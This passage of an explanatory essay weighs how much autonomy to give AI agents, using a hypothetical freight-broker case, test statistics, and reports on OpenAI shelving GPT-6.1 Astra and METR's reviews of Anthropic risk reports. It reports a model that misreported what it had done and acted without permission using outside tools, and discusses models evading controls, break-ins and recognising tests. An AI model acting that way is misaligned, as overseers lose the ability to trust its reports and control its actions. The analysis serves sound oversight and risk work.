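These figures don't all count the same acts or the same models, but they differ most in how often a model had the opportunity. A first pass through the 481 million records flagged only 9.2 million for possible signs of internet access. The institute's test deliberately gave every run internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off. The models can be made to look safe or dangerous by quoting either one in 120 million or one in five, so a buyer needs the rate for situations like their own.

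### When 6,000 trials are too few

The average result is a good guide for a broker that can absorb a $50,000 loss. But if the broker has only $40,000 in reserve, one serious act would put it out of business. Over 10,000 bookings, the chance of at least one such act is about 18 per cent if B works unsupervised, 5 per cent if an employee approves A's bookings, and 0.2 per cent if the employee approves B's. Supervising B earns six cents less per booking than supervising A, or $600 less in total, which is a small price for nearly eliminating a 5 per cent chance of ruin. This broker should therefore use B, even though it lost the contest, and have an employee approve its bookings.

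If an agent could do irreversible harm, more evidence is also needed before it works unsupervised. To keep the chance of ruin below 1 per cent over 10,000 bookings, the agent's rate of ruinous errors would have to be below about one in a million. Showing this would take about three million trials without such an error, which hardly anyone can run. Making the harmful act impossible is usually easier, for instance by giving the agent no means of signing long contracts. The case for prevention is even stronger when the harm is a death or a leaked secret, because no reserve of money can reverse it.

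Copies of an agent share its faults, which weakens the evidence from tests. If the broker reaches 6,000 trials by running the same 60 bookings a hundred times each, it has learned a lot about those 60 and almost nothing about other bookings. Similarly, the nine bad runs in the institute's test all came from one model facing the same kind of challenge, so they weren't independent failures.

Shared faults can also cause large, sudden losses once an agent is in use. If a dishonest haulier finds a wording that makes A sign anything, and 1,000 copies of A are at work, they could sign 1,000 bad contracts in an afternoon and lose $50 million. A thousand employees would make plenty of mistakes, but they wouldn't all fall for the same wording on the same day. When mistakes are spread over years, people also have a chance to fix the cause after the first one.

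Evidence can become out of date when conditions change. The mistaken internet connection that led to the four break-ins Anthropic found also meant that the testers were running a different experiment from the one they thought they were running. An agent's owner can cause the same problem by connecting the agent to a new database or accepting an update without reading the notes.

Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates" as a remedy. An outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, would test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate. The certificate would cover only that agent, with those tools, in that environment. If any of these changed, the developer would have to renew it, though the process could be quicker after a minor change. However, nobody can be sure a change is minor without testing how it affects the agent's behavior.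 The principle that permission lapses when conditions change is still a good one, and a company can adopt it without waiting for certificates.

### What too little autonomy costs

Having someone approve every action can cost more than the harm it prevents. Suppose B makes a million bookings a year and a serious act costs $5,000. B would commit about 20 such acts, costing $100,000. Approving every booking would cost $1 million and prevent $99,000 of that loss. The broker would spend about ten times what the protection is worth, and its customers would probably bear some of the cost.

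Some useful work would never get done. If an agent could recover an average of 60 cents by querying each small overcharge on a customer's account, checking every query at $1 each would cost more than the queries recovered. Nobody would notice the missed refunds, because customers would never have known they could get them.

Delay does harm as well. If a lorry carrying medicine breaks down at two in the morning, an agent could find a replacement in minutes, but not if it needs approval from someone who is asleep. People also make mistakes when they intervene, as the woman with diabetes did when she overruled her agent.

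Checking everything can make the dangerous cases less safe, because attention is limited. A clerk who has to approve 500 payments a day has less than a minute for each. If Agent 7 paid 480 routine bills on its own, the clerk could spend 20 minutes on each of the other 20, including every change of bank details. The agent's extra autonomy would probably reduce the company's losses from fraud.

### A more capable model that OpenAI held back

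In September 2026, OpenAI had a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help. OpenAI planned to release it in October but decided not to. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons in an interview for scrapping the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was less honest than its predecessor with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to continue a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

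The model had become better at working alone but less likely to ask before it acted. This kind of improvement tempts people to stop supervising an agent. A buyer who judged the model only by the tasks it finished would have seen that improvement without noticing that the model asked less often.

If OpenAI had released the model and told customers to approve its actions, dishonesty would have made that approval less reliable, because the approver often depends on the agent's own account of what it has done. In the broker's terms, an agent that misreports its bookings commits more serious acts, and the employee stops a smaller share of them. OpenAI also couldn't have made its customers read what they approved.

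This evidence is limited because Jain's account describes OpenAI's own tests without saying how large the declines were, and after a summer of break-ins the company had reason to want to look careful. Still, OpenAI gave up a planned release of its most capable model, which is more persuasive than a statement of principle. The case also doesn't show that more capable models must behave worse. By November, independent testers were ranking a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had been willing to release.

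### When weakness is the safeguard

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or on training in good conduct. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

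They describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing. For a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had much more access to the company's data, but this review covered a different danger, the automation of AI research. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

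Limited capability is a good reason to think that a system is safe for now. Parents of a toddler can leave the car keys on the hall table because the child can't reach the pedals. But that reason stops applying as the child grows, even if the child's character doesn't change. By the time the child is fifteen, the parents need to be able to trust the child not to take the car, or keep the keys somewhere safer.

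A stronger model might need much more assurance than a weaker one. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model has a 5 per cent chance of attempting some disastrous act, a 2 per cent chance of being able to carry it out, and a 10 per cent chance of getting past the controls. If these are independent, the risk is one in 10,000. If a new model has a 60 per cent chance of being able to carry out the act and nothing else changes, the risk is 30 times higher, at 30 in 10,000.

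To bring the risk back down without better controls, the developer would have to reduce the chance of an attempt from 5 per cent to about 0.17 per cent, and show that it had done so. Under the rule of three, the number of clean trials needed to support a rate is three divided by that rate, which is 60 for the first figure and about 1,800 for the second. The stronger model therefore has to be 30 times less likely to misbehave, and its developer needs 30 times as much evidence, to leave everyone as safe as before.

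This may understate the problem, because a stronger model may also be better at getting past the controls and at recognising a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It acknowledges, as limits of this argument, that those capabilities may be stronger than the company believes and might change suddenly as models get larger. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also relied partly on limited capabilities. Models have become much more capable since then. Anthropic's rating of the danger has risen from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document.

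Greater capability reduces some risks. A more capable agent will misread fewer invoices and spot more forgeries, and Mythos 5.1 behaved better than its weaker predecessor in Anthropic's tests. If most of the serious things an agent does wrong are honest mistakes, a stronger version may well need less supervision. But an owner should ask why the present arrangement is safe. If the company lets Agent 7 work alone because it has kept to its limits through thousands of real payments, some of that evidence applies to a better version, though the company should test it again. If the reason is that Agent 7 has never been able to get into the payroll system, that reason no longer holds for a version that beats every rival at navigating unfamiliar software.
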